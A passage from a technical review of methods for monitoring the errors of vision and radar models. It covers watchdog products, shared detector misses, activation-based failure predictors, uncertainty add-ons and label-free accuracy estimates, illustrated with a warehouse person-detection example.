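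A second visual model may be too expensive even for hospitals. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes the cost of using several visual models to check a commercial haemorrhage detector as prohibitive. The study instead used language models to extract radiologists' findings from their reports, then compared these with the detector's results. This method works only after a radiologist has read the scan.

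### Squint's watchdog and its second-stage model

 

Squint AI sells software that checks a vision model's predictions. *Squinting Vision Pipelines* (Wenger, 2025), a set of talk slides by the company's chief technology officer, describes how it works. A program called the watchdog flags predictions from the base model that fall in regions where the classes overlap. Unflagged predictions go straight to the application. When a prediction is flagged, the image can go to a second-stage "squinting" model or to a person. Alternatively, the application gets a signal to try again.

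The slides report one experiment, on a breast-cancer dataset of 126,056 images. These are the company's own results.

| System | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.63% |
| Watchdog and human review | 2.02% |
| Watchdog and second-stage model | 1.79% |

The slides omit the share of images that the watchdog referred to a human, and without it the middle row is hard to interpret. A lower limit follows from the error rates. Each corrected error requires at least one referral, so the referred share r must satisfy

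r ≥ 10.63% − 2.02% = 8.61%

The watchdog could refer as few as 8.61 percent of images only if every referral was an error and the reviewer corrected them all. If one referral in three was an error, it would have to refer about 26 percent. A watchdog that picked images at random could also reach the 2.02 percent error rate by referring 81 percent of them to a reviewer who was always right. The error rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the watchdog detects errors well or no better than chance.

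The last row raises a similar problem. The second-stage model is a Vision Transformer, a different type of network from the base model, and the slides don't give its error rate on the whole dataset. If that rate is 1.79 percent or lower, an operator could use the Vision Transformer alone for every image.

In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Squint Cognition Demonstration of Catching High-Confidence YOLO Errors in Real Time* (2026), a YOLO object detector confuses Skittles with M&Ms and gives the wrong answer a high confidence score, and a second model corrects the error. This shows how a second model can help when the detector is wrong but its confidence score is high, though the company published no error rates with the demonstration.

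### When both models miss the same person

The value of a second model depends on whether it fails on the same people as the first. The share of people missed by both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose each detector misses 5 percent of people. If their errors are independent, the second detector misses 5 percent of the people the first one misses, so both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of people. If the second detector instead misses half of the people the first one misses, both miss 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent, ten times as many.

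| Share of the first detector's misses that the second repeats | Missed by both, per 10,000 people | Missed by only one, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 25 | 950 |
| 25% | 125 | 750 |
| 50% | 250 | 500 |
| 100% | 500 | 0 |

The last column shows what the monitor can measure. When detectors share more of their misses, they disagree less often, so a pair with few disagreements may be more dangerous than a pair with many.

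The two detectors' misses are unlikely to be independent because both detectors receive the same pixels. Any detector will have difficulty finding a worker who is crouching, mostly behind a pallet or tiny in the image, and both products may have been trained on the same public photographs. A more accurate second detector limits how many people both can miss, since that number can't exceed the number it misses alone. A second camera at another angle may help more, because a pallet that hides a worker from the first camera may not hide them from the second.

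Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors on CT scans in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. They trained five networks of different designs to find bleeding and compared their answers with those of an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 scans. The product was wrong on 592 scans, and on 138 of these (23 percent), all five networks gave the same wrong answer. If the networks' errors on those 592 scans had been independent and equally frequent, each network would have had to be wrong on about 75 percent of them for all five to be wrong together that often. Most of the shared errors involved very faint bleeds or features that looked like bleeding.

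Training the networks required up to 18,370 labelled scans. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks' performance also differed by gender, age and race. The monitor can therefore work less well for some groups than its average performance suggests.

Shared misses can distort a product comparison too. Aidoc, which sells a haemorrhage detector, describes a comparison of it with a competitor's on 1,192 scans, in which radiologists settled the cases where the two disagreed. The study found bleeding in 147 scans and a sensitivity of 99.2 percent for Aidoc's product. If nobody checked the scans on which both products agreed, any scan with a bleed that both missed would have been counted as healthy. Counting ten such scans correctly would lower the sensitivity to about 93 percent.

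### What disagreement proves

If a monitor and the model it checks give opposite answers about whether a scan shows bleeding, one of them must be wrong, and it may well be the monitor. In the test by Fang and colleagues, at least one of the five networks disagreed with the product on 1,302 scans, and the product was right on 65 percent of those scans.

For the other comparisons, a disagreement proves an error only under extra assumptions. A worker may have stepped out of view between two frames. A detector may fail on a blurred copy and still be right about the live image. For depth, Sudhakar and colleagues state that conflicting predictions can't all be correct if the scene is static and the program has matched the regions perfectly.

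Agreement between models is useful evidence that a prediction is correct, but it does not rule out an error. When all five networks agreed with the haemorrhage product, it was wrong on 8.5 percent of scans, compared with 20 percent overall. In the aisle example, both detectors can miss the same worker, and the operator can measure how often this happens only by having someone label frames in which neither detector reported anyone.

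## Reading the internal signals of an unchanged model

When the base model and a second detector both miss a worker, comparing their outputs won't reveal the error. A monitor with access to the base model's internals can look for evidence of it in the *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next.

### Why the final score misleads

An image classifier ends by computing a raw score for each class, called a *logit*, and converting the logits into confidences that add up to 1. The conversion depends only on the gaps between the logits. If two classes have logits of 2 and 0, the confidence in the first class is 0.88. Doubling the logits to 4 and 0 raises it to 0.98, although the image and the decision are the same.

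Standard training rewards this kind of doubling. In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) prove that the usual training loss (cross-entropy) approaches zero only as the gap between the right class's score and the others grows without limit. A network that gets every training image right can therefore lower its loss further by spreading its scores apart. It may also produce equally wide gaps for new images it gets wrong. The size of the raw scores is no better as evidence, because scores of 0 and −10 give the same loss as scores of 10 and 0.

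A missed object is an even harder case because it may have no score at all. *TRIM* tested a detector's highest confidence score in each frame as a monitor, treating a low score as a warning. The AUROC was 0.44, slightly worse than chance, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them usually scores high. In the aisle, high scores for five visible workers would keep such a monitor from warning about a missed sixth.

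The activations, by contrast, cover every part of the image, even where the detector reports nothing. Zimmermann and colleagues monitored three layers of YOLOv8l, which together produce about 2.7 million values per image. A worker half hidden by a pallet may produce a weak response in those layers that the final layers then suppress. The activations also reflect conditions in which detectors tend to fail, such as clutter. But only an experiment can show whether a monitor can detect these signs among millions of other values.

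### Training a monitor on missed people

The monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (KGFP) predicts whether the detector has missed anyone in an image. Zimmermann and colleagues used COCO photographs in which every person already had a hand-drawn box. They ran the detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 and labelled an image "unsafe" if at least one person's box matched no detection at an IoU of 0.5, and "safe" otherwise. Software can assign these labels once the people have boxes.

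For each new image, the monitor works as follows:

1. The detector processes the image, and the monitor copies the activations from three layers, which serve to find small, medium and large objects.
2. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, turns the same image into a vector of 768 numbers that describes the whole picture.
3. A small network combines the three sets of activations, using the DINO vector to decide which parts to emphasise, and compresses the result to 64 numbers, called a.
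4. Another small network compresses the DINO vector to 64 numbers, called b.
5. The monitor computes the cosine of the angle between the two short vectors.

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Training leaves YOLOv8l and DINO fixed and adjusts only the small networks, so that a and b point in similar directions for safe images and different directions for unsafe ones. In the main tests, the monitor rejected an image if s was below 0.843.

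Zimmermann and colleagues chose the cosine partly because it should make a warning the default. Two random vectors of 64 numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular, so their cosine has a negligible chance of reaching 0.843. But the vectors a trained network produces for unfamiliar images aren't random, so this argument offers limited protection. The cosine also contributed little to the results, since replacing it with an ordinary classifier lowered the main score by only 0.8 percentage points.

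### What the 84.5 percent means

The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5 percent of safe images. The detector found 64.3 percent of the people in the 2,693 test photographs, and 84.5 percent of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted.

The monitor achieves this by setting images aside, and the detector doesn't find a single extra person. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report how many images the monitor rejected, but a lower limit follows from their figures. The people whom the detector found in accepted images can't outnumber all the people it found, so the accepted images contain at most

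0.643 / 0.845 = 76 percent

of the people. At least 24 percent were therefore in rejected images. The true share is probably a good deal higher, since 24 percent would require every person in the rejected images to be one whom the detector missed.

A monitor could also do fairly well on this task by recognising crowds. If a detector has an independent 0.9 probability of finding each person, it misses someone in 10 percent of images with one person and in 88 percent of images with twenty. The researchers didn't compare their monitor with a simple count of detected people. Recognising crowds would be of little use in an aisle with one or two workers.

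The comparison methods all did much worse on ordinary photographs. The three OOD methods, which check the detector's activations for unusual values, raised the figure to only 65.1–65.5 percent. A monitor trained on the same safe and unsafe labels, but given only the DINO vector as input, reached 69.1 percent, so the labels alone are not enough and the detector's activations matter a great deal.

It is less clear how much DINO adds, because the published comparisons include no monitor trained on the labels and the detector's activations without a second network. An operator would want to know this, since DINO has 86 million parameters and must process every image the monitor checks. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't measure the delay this adds. They suggest checking only one in every few frames of a video, which would save computing power but leave the frames in between unchecked.

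### Cartoons, tattoos and bad weather

COCO-O contains images that differ from ordinary photographs in six ways. Zimmermann and colleagues tested their monitor on it without further training or a change of threshold. The table gives the share of people found in the accepted images. The last column gives results for an OOD method that measures the distance to the nearest safe training images.

| Images | Detector alone | With KGFP | With nearest-neighbour method |
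|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.1% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 14.3% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 32.7% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 32.8% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Average of the six | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The gain shrinks from 20 percentage points on ordinary photographs to 5 on the new kinds. The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for both, but its results table lists 34.2 percent for the new kinds.

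The detector fails on nearly every tattoo image, so a good monitor would have rejected nearly all of them. Yet in the images that KGFP accepted, the detector still missed 88 percent of the people. Drawings of people don't matter to a warehouse operator, but these images show what can happen when failures have causes that are missing from the training set. Bad weather is more relevant to a loading dock, and in bad-weather images the monitor removed only about a sixth of the misses.

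The simpler nearest-neighbour method beat KGFP on sketches and handmade objects. These images look so unlike photographs that how unusual an image is gives a good indication of whether the model will fail on it.

### Adding time: TRIM on lidar

*TRIM* tests whether a monitor does better when it reads activations from several successive frames. The base model, CenterPoint, detects vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in lidar point clouds rather than pictures.

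An activation map can have thousands of positions, so the monitor reduces each channel of the map to five numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The largest version reads 640 channels from three places in the detector, which gives 3,200 numbers per frame. A small network then uses the numbers from the last few frames to estimate the probability that the detector is missing at least one object in the corridor ahead, which is 50 metres long and 11 metres wide.

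The monitor trained on 22,507 frames from the nuScenes driving dataset, of which 3,040 contained a miss. On 150 other driving scenes, using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 and lowered the false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection from 82 to 76 percent.

A false-alarm rate of 76 percent makes the monitor nearly useless as an alarm. About 15 percent of the test frames contained a miss, so in 1,000 frames the monitor would flag about 145 of the 152 frames with a miss and about 640 of the 848 without one. Only 18 percent of its warnings would be right, compared with 15 percent if it flagged frames at random. *TRIM* presents the monitor as an extra signal that takes little computation and can be combined with others.

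The experiments are more useful for choosing which layers and how many frames to monitor. Combining the two early groups of layers worked best. Adding a later group made the result worse, and that group alone scored only 0.637. Two frames, half a second apart, helped about as much as eight. When the monitor had to predict misses half a second ahead, its AUROC stayed at about 0.70, perhaps because many misses last at least that long.

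The network that makes the final estimate takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and computing the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a fast graphics card. A camera monitor could compute the same five statistics as easily, but *TRIM* covers one lidar detector and one dataset, so it is unknown whether the small gain would carry over to video.

### Three ways to add uncertainty to a fixed network

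KGFP and TRIM learn from labelled misses, while a related group of methods estimates how uncertain a network is about each prediction. Researchers divide this uncertainty into two kinds. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as with a sharp picture of a vehicle unlike any in the training set, and would shrink with more training data. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, as with a blurred picture of a coat that might be a person.

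**A module in the middle.** Xu and Fan (2026), in *CUPID*, split a trained network at one layer. The first part turns the image into activations m, and the second part, F, turns m into a prediction. Their module takes m and produces an altered version, m′. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference that the alteration makes:

U = ‖F(m) − F(m′)‖₁

The double bars with the subscript mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gives glaucoma a probability of 0.9 from the original activations and 0.6 from the altered ones, the probability of "healthy" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so U is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

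During training, the module learns to change the activations as much as it can without changing the prediction. Its loss is

‖F(m) − F(m′)‖₁ − λ‖m′ − m‖₁

where λ sets how strongly training rewards large changes. On familiar images, the module should make changes that the rest of the network ignores. On unfamiliar images, the same habits of alteration are more likely to disturb the prediction. A second branch estimates aleatoric uncertainty by learning from labelled examples how large the errors tend to be.

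Xu and Fan trained the module on 8,000 labelled eye photographs and, separately, on 10,015 labelled pictures of skin lesions. The aleatoric score was better at separating wrong from right predictions on the eye photographs, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.77 for the epistemic score, while the epistemic score was better on the skin lesions, with 0.86 against 0.77. For recognising eye photographs from a different collection, the epistemic score reached 0.88 and the aleatoric score 0.38, well below chance. An operator would need labelled errors to find out which score to use.

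The module adds its own computation and a second run of F. In one comparison, it processed a test set in 10 seconds, while a common alternative, which runs the network ten times with parts of it switched off at random, took 50 seconds.

*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Gaussian Process Activations, or GAPA. A network's activation functions are simple rules that each layer applies to its values, such as "set negative values to zero". GAPA replaces these functions with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives both a mean and a variance for every input. The variance is small near stored examples and grows with distance from them.

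The mean stays equal to the original value because of how the researchers set up the process. They use φ itself as the starting guess. Then they correct it with stored inputs Z from the training images, whose outputs Y also come from φ:

mean(z) = φ(z) + A(z) · (Y − φ(Z)) = φ(z)

A(z) sets how much each stored example counts. Since Y equals φ(Z), the bracket is zero and there is nothing to correct. The variance is not zero. With one stored example at distance r and no noise, it would be

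v(z) = c² (1 − exp(−r² / L²))

where c² is the largest possible variance and L is a length typical of the data. The variance is 0 at the stored example, 63 percent of the maximum at distance L and 98 percent at 2L. In practice, GAPA uses the 50 nearest stored points and a matrix version of this formula, then carries the variance through the remaining layers to the output.

GAPA requires one pass over the training images but no labels. Buyers rarely have the vendor's images, which also limits their use of novelty scores, but the vendor could run the pass and supply the stored points.

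Bergna and colleagues tested GAPA on small image classifiers trained on everyday objects, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar input. For one classifier, GAPA raised the AUROC for telling familiar from unfamiliar images from 0.885 to 0.931, and increased the run time for the test from 0.76 to 2.85 seconds. Another method scored about the same (0.928) but took 273 seconds. GAPA also needs memory for its stored points. These results concern unfamiliar images, so they don't show how well GAPA would find errors on ordinary frames.

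**Rescaling the final scores.** The Evidential Transformation Network (ETN) of Chun and colleagues leaves the inside of the model alone. A small added network reads the last hidden layer and chooses a positive factor A for each image. The method multiplies the raw scores z by A and converts them into amounts of evidence, one for each class:

α = log(1 + exp(Az)) + b

The confidence in a class is its share of the total evidence, and a small total means the model has little basis for its prediction. Suppose the raw scores are 4 and 0, and b is 1. With A = 10, the evidence is 41 and 1.7, and the confidence in the first class is 0.96. With A = 0.1, the evidence is 1.9 and 1.7, and the confidence is 0.53. The model predicts the first class in both cases. ETN draws 20 values of A from a distribution and averages the results, which adds little delay because only the last step is repeated.

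The added network needs about 2,500 labelled images for a ten-class task and 10,000 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. ETN kept the ImageNet classifier's accuracy of 79.6 percent, as did two other methods that only rescale the scores. The seven methods in the researchers' main comparison lowered it to 70 percent or less. ETN's confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.92 on the ten-class task but only 0.69 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, scaling the scores by a single fixed factor for all images separated them slightly better but was much worse at recognising unfamiliar images.

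| Method | What the operator needs | Running cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID | The network in two parts, and thousands of labelled images | The module and a second run of the later layers | AUROC of 0.86–0.87 for errors on medical images, using the better branch |
| GAPA | The network's layers and its training images, without labels | About 3.5 times the run time on small classifiers, plus memory | AUROC of 0.93–0.95 for unfamiliar images on two of them |
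| ETN | Raw scores, the last hidden layer and a small labelled set | Very small | AUROC of 0.92 and 0.69 for errors on two classification tasks |

None of the three papers tests an object detector. A detector gives a list of detections instead of a classifier's single answer per image. Altering its activations might add or remove boxes, so CUPID's formula would need a rule for matching the original list to the altered one. ETN would need the raw scores from before the detector discards its weak candidates, because the finished detections would include no score to rescale for the worker behind the pallet.

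### Three meanings of "unchanged"

Sellers and researchers use phrases such as "without modifying the model" to mean any of three things: the *weights* are unchanged; the *predictions* are unchanged, so the application receives the same boxes, classes and scores as before; or the *executable*, the compiled program that runs on the site's computer, is unchanged.

Capsa, a Themis AI product, shows how easily these get mixed up. The company sells it as a wrapper around a customer's existing model, but an account published by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the company has its roots, describes it as modifying the model. The two descriptions are compatible, because to a programmer a wrapper is code that other programs call in place of the original. That code may pass everything on unchanged or rebuild the original with extra parts, so a buyer can't tell from the word "wrapper"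 which of the three things stays the same.

All five research methods in this section keep the weights fixed, but they differ in the other two respects.

| Method | Predictions | Executable |
|---|---|---|
| KGFP and TRIM | Same, with a warning beside them | Changes if the program doesn't already expose the layers |
| CUPID | Same, with uncertainty scores beside them | Changes, because the later layers must also run on altered values |
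| GAPA | Mean raw scores stay the same, but confidences can change | Changes, because new functions replace the old ones |
| ETN | Same order of classes, but different confidences | Stays the same only if the program already exposes the raw scores and the last hidden layer |

GAPA is guaranteed to preserve predictions only if the application picks the class with the highest mean raw score, because those scores stay the same. Bergna and colleagues compute the confidences from adjusted scores, dividing each mean by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance for that class. Suppose the mean scores for "person" and "pallet" are 3.0 and 2.8, and the variances are 10 and 0. The adjusted scores are 1.35 and 2.8, so an application that picks the class with the highest confidence would change its answer from "person" to "pallet". The classifiers' accuracy stayed the same in the published tests, so such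 reversals were probably rare.

Only the simplest form of ETN, with one factor per image and the same b for every class, is guaranteed to preserve the order of the classes. Versions with a separate factor for each class often reduced accuracy. Even when the order is preserved, a change in confidence can affect which objects a detector reports. If rescaling lowers a worker's score from 0.55 to 0.45 and the application still uses a threshold of 0.5, the worker is dropped from the list of detections. The operator can avoid this by sending the original scores to the safety rules and the new ones only to the monitor.

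To certify a product, inspectors normally assess a particular program on particular hardware, including how quickly it responds. An inference engine rebuilt to export extra layers has the same weights but is a different program, so the old certificate doesn't extend to it. The unchanged weights are a good reason to expect similar behaviour and may make a new assessment easier. Unchanged predictions are stronger evidence, but an operator can check them only on a finite set of images.

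One way around the problem is to leave the certified program alone and run a second copy of the model on another computer, with its layers exposed for the monitor to read. This requires a model file from the vendor and enough hardware to run the detector twice, and both copies must receive the same frames. Before relying on the second copy, an installer should run both on the same recorded video and compare their bounding boxes.

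The second computer is useful even for a monitor that only reads exported values. If DINO and the detector share a graphics processor, the detector may slow down and a forklift may receive its stop command late, even though the model is unchanged.

### Finding enough failures to learn from

A monitor like KGFP or TRIM can learn only from recorded failures. In *TRIM*'s training data, 13.5 percent of frames contained a miss. A warehouse detector with one fixed view should fail less often, which makes failures harder to collect. If it misses someone in one frame out of 200, an operator would need about 608,000 labelled frames to gather as many failures as *TRIM* had. Many of those failures would be near-copies, since a worker behind a pallet may stay hidden for hundreds of frames in a row.

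The choice of labelled images also matters. Zimmermann and colleagues took their safe and unsafe labels from COCO images that YOLOv8l had been trained on. A detector usually makes fewer mistakes on its training images than on new ones, and the mistakes may be of a different kind. Frames from the operator's own cameras avoid this problem, unless the vendor trained the detector on them.

Software can produce extra failures by blurring or darkening labelled frames, as Becker and colleagues did for their monitor. Installers can also stage scenes in a closed aisle, with people crouching behind pallets or standing at the far end. Both methods add only the kinds of failure someone anticipated.

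When the vendor updates the detector, the operator can reuse the boxes already drawn around people. The operator can run the new version on the same frames, use software to identify which images are now unsafe, and retrain the monitor.

A monitor trained at one site may work less well at the next. With the same detector, KGFP's AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images fell from 0.93 on ordinary photographs to 0.80 on the COCO-O images. That is still far better than chance, so some of what the monitor learned carries over. But a threshold chosen for the old site could reject a quite different share of good frames at the new one.

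Suppose workers at a cold store start wearing reflective foil capes, and the detector misses them. KGFP was trained on misses of people who were small, partly hidden or in awkward poses, so it may accept these frames. A nearest-neighbour method is not trained on misses, but it may do better here, as it did on sketches, by flagging the capes as new. Running both would probably catch more failures but would also produce two sets of false alarms. If the capes fill only a few dozen pixels at the far end of the aisle, both methods may fail to flag them.

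## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

An operator may want a single figure for the whole week, such as the share of frames the base model got right. Shift tests measure how far the images have changed, and consensus scores measure how stable the boxes are, but neither measures accuracy. A *label-free accuracy estimate* is meant to provide that figure from new images without ground truth, usually with the help of some older labelled images.

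### Average confidence and average thresholded confidence

Researchers developed most of these estimates for classifiers, which give one answer per image. Suppose a classifier labels each frame of the aisle "occupied" or "empty" and attaches a confidence c to its answer. If the confidence were well calibrated, its mean over n frames would match the accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

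This estimate is called *average confidence*. It usually needs a correction first, because networks tend to produce scores that are too high. The standard correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the raw class scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled images.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replaced the mean with a count. Their method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), works like this:

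1. Run the classifier on 1,000 labelled frames. Suppose it gets 900 right.
2. Set a threshold so that 900 of the 1,000 confidence scores are above it.
3. Run the classifier on 1,000 new frames and count the scores above the same threshold. If there are 780, the estimated accuracy is 78 percent.

Some of the 900 frames above the threshold will be misclassified, and some correctly classified frames will score below it. The estimate is correct as long as these two groups are the same size, and the method relies on that remaining true for the new frames.

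The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for one type of network after temperature scaling. In the Living-17 and Nonliving-26 tests, the new photographs show unfamiliar subtypes of familiar categories, and some of the photographs are also degraded.

| Change in the photographs | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, collected again | 6.0 | 0.8 |
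| ImageNet, artificially degraded | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was better in every row. An error of 0.8 points would be good enough for most purposes, but an error of 18 points would not, and an operator without labels can't tell which row applies.

### When wrong answers score high

Suppose 150 of the 780 high-scoring frames show workers in thick winter coats, and the classifier calls all 150 empty with a confidence of 0.97. The estimate stays at 78 percent, but even if the method is right about all other frames, the true accuracy is only 63 percent.

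Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, measured this kind of failure by training networks to recognise broad categories, such as dogs, from some subtypes and testing them on others. On familiar subtypes, one common network had an accuracy of 91.0 percent and a mean confidence of 93.4 percent. On new subtypes, its accuracy fell to 60.7 percent but its mean confidence fell only to 82.3 percent, so using mean confidence to estimate accuracy would have given a figure almost 22 points too high.

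The researchers then degraded images of the familiar subtypes until the network lost as much accuracy on them as it had on the new subtypes. Across four datasets, confidence fell by an average of 17 points on the degraded images and 10 points on the new subtypes. A confidence-based estimate should therefore work better for a fogged lens than for a new model of forklift.

Temperature scaling fitted on familiar subtypes narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy on new subtypes but didn't close it. Rescaling also can't correct how the scores are ranked. On most of the datasets, the AUROC for distinguishing correct predictions from incorrect ones dropped by 0.15 to 0.18 on new subtypes.

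Rare classes cause a different problem. If only 5 percent of frames show a person, a classifier that labels every frame "empty" is 95 percent accurate but detects no one. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, note that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one, so a single correction for both can make the problem worse. Their tool, MOVAL, uses labelled images to fit a separate correction for each class.

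With well-calibrated probabilities, the tool can also estimate recall. For example, among 100 frames called empty with a confidence of 0.7, about 30 should contain a person. Li and colleagues report that MOVAL reduced the estimation error by 43 percent on real-world classification tasks, and by more than half when the model labelled every pixel. They mainly tested changes in image acquisition, such as a different scanner, which resemble a new camera more than a new kind of forklift.

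All these estimates use evidence from the model they are meant to check. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that this evidence becomes less reliable as the images change, and adds signals from a large outside model. These signals can help with the coats if the outside model recognises people wearing them.

### Why the estimate runs high: a radar study

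*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the overestimates. The radar detector classifies each echo as a target, such as a ship, or as clutter, such as a reflection from waves. It scores every echo, including those from targets it misses, whereas a camera detector may output nothing for a person it misses.

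Average confidence estimates the error rate by comparing each output with the detector's own answer. If the detector calls an echo a target with a probability of 0.95, the gap is 0.05, and the estimated error rate is the mean of these gaps. But the detector's answer is always the label closest to its output, and Zang and colleagues prove that any other set of labels would give an error estimate at least as high.

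Their correction, *probabilistic optimal transport* (POT), compares the outputs with a set of labels that has the same proportions as the older labelled data. It pairs outputs with labels so that the total gap between them is as small as possible.

Suppose half of the older echoes came from targets. On 1,000 new echoes, the detector answers "clutter" 800 times and "target" 200 times, always with a confidence of 0.95. Average confidence gives an error rate of 5 percent. But if half of the new echoes also come from targets, the detector must have missed at least 300. POT has 500 target labels to assign and can pair only 200 of them with echoes that the detector called targets. The other 300 go to echoes it called clutter, with a gap of 0.95 each:

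(700 × 0.05 + 300 × 0.95) / 1,000 = 0.32

The estimated error rate rises from 5 to 32 percent. A variant called TPOT counts the gaps above a threshold instead of averaging them, which limits the effect of a few extreme outputs. The threshold comes from labelled data, as in ATC.

The researchers tested the methods on 71 recordings of the sea off Yantai, China, made over three days in conditions from calm to rough. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70. The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points. The average gives equal weight to each group of recordings with similar true error rates, so rare severe failures count as much as common mild ones.

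| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| ATC (better version) | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| POT | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| TPOT | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Average confidence and ATC did worst where the detector failed most, which is when an operator most needs a warning.

POT's advantage depends on class proportions staying the same. The recordings probably suited it, since two of the targets were steel buoys. In a warehouse, the share of occupied frames changes with every shift. If half of the labelled frames showed a person but only 5 percent of the night frames did, POT would estimate an error rate of about 45 percent for a perfect classifier.

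The method can also miss errors when its assumption holds. If a detector starts mislabelling some buoys as ships and equally many ships as buoys, its predicted proportions of ships and buoys stay the same. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such errors.

### Estimating how a detector behaves under current conditions

A person detector's recall and precision depend on its confidence threshold, so one accuracy figure is not enough to describe its performance. Becker and colleagues' method, *Detector Operating Behavior Inference* (DOBI), estimates recall and precision at every threshold from a single unlabelled image.

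The researchers used a fixed detector, YOLOv10-Nano, and altered labelled photographs in 17 artificial ways, including noise, blur, fog, compression and coarse pixels. With the unaltered photographs, this made 18 conditions. For each condition, they ran the detector at different thresholds and recorded its recall, precision and number of false detections per image.

The monitor takes the detector's internal signals at three scales and keeps only the mean and maximum of each channel, a total of 896 numbers. From these, a small network predicts curves of recall, precision and false detections against the threshold. During training, all images in a condition share the same target curves, measured over the whole condition. The predicted curves therefore estimate how the detector performs on images like the input image.

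Becker and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,650 other photographs, each in 52 versions. The average gap between the predicted and true precision-recall curves was 0.054, compared with 0.128 for always predicting the average curve. Combining the predictions for 32 images from the same condition lowered the error only to 0.044, so most of the remaining error was systematic.

They also used the predicted curves to choose a confidence threshold for each image. The table gives the resulting *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the 18 conditions.

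| How the threshold was chosen | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| One threshold, best for unaltered images | 0.6407 |
| One threshold, from the average behaviour over all conditions | 0.6536 |
| DOBI, separately for each image | 0.6604 |
| Stored threshold for the true condition | 0.6604 |
| Best threshold for each condition, found with the test labels | 0.6620 |

DOBI came close to the best possible result, but a better fixed threshold would have provided about two thirds of its gain over the threshold for unaltered images. Recall over all images rose from 0.51 to 0.57, while false detections more than doubled, from 0.15 to 0.33 per image. When the researchers instead used the predictions to try to keep false detections below 0.1 per image, the detector exceeded that limit in about 10 of the 18 conditions. After an adjustment based on labelled images, it stayed within the limit in all of them.

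A simpler monitor, which predicts an image's condition and looks up the stored curves for it, did as well on these known conditions. It predicted the correct condition for only 76 percent of images, but many of its mistakes were between conditions that affect the detector similarly. Its curves were more accurate than DOBI's, and its macro F1 was 0.6596, or 0.6608 when it blended the curves of several likely conditions. On new combinations of two degradations, a finer version of DOBI had a lower average error than the blended lookup, mainly because it made fewer large mistakes, but the lookup was slightly better on the typical combination.

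Conditions missing from the training set are harder. In one test, the researchers left one type of degradation out of training and then tested on it. The monitor still beat the average curve on noise and fog. It did worse on glass blur, which looks like a view through textured glass, with a curve error of 0.161 compared with 0.099 for the average curve.

The main tests contain no natural changes, but Becker and colleagues also trained monitors on real driving photographs, grouped by type of road and by day or night. For people, the monitor's curve error was 0.036, compared with 0.059 for the average curve and 0.041 for a monitor that used only the image's brightness. Choosing thresholds with the monitor raised F1 by 0.006. On city streets at night, the average curve was more accurate than the monitor. The training and test photographs came from the same collection, so it remains unknown how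 well such a monitor would work at a site that contributed no labelled images.

### The same images with different correct answers

Concept drift changes which labels are correct without changing the images. Suppose a classifier labels each load on a forklift "safe" or "unsafe" at a site that allows stacks up to 2 metres high, and it is right about 950 of 1,000 loads. The site then lowers the limit to 1.5 metres, but the drivers keep stacking as before. If 150 loads are between the two limits and the classifier correctly labelled them all safe under the old rule, those 150 labels are now wrong, and accuracy has dropped from 95 to 80 percent.

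A second warehouse could have identical images but a limit that is still 2 metres. The classifier's answers, confidence scores and layer values would be the same in both places, so any label-free method would have to give both the same estimate. That estimate would be wrong by at least 7.5 points in one of them. Recording another million frames wouldn't help, since they would be the same in both warehouses too.

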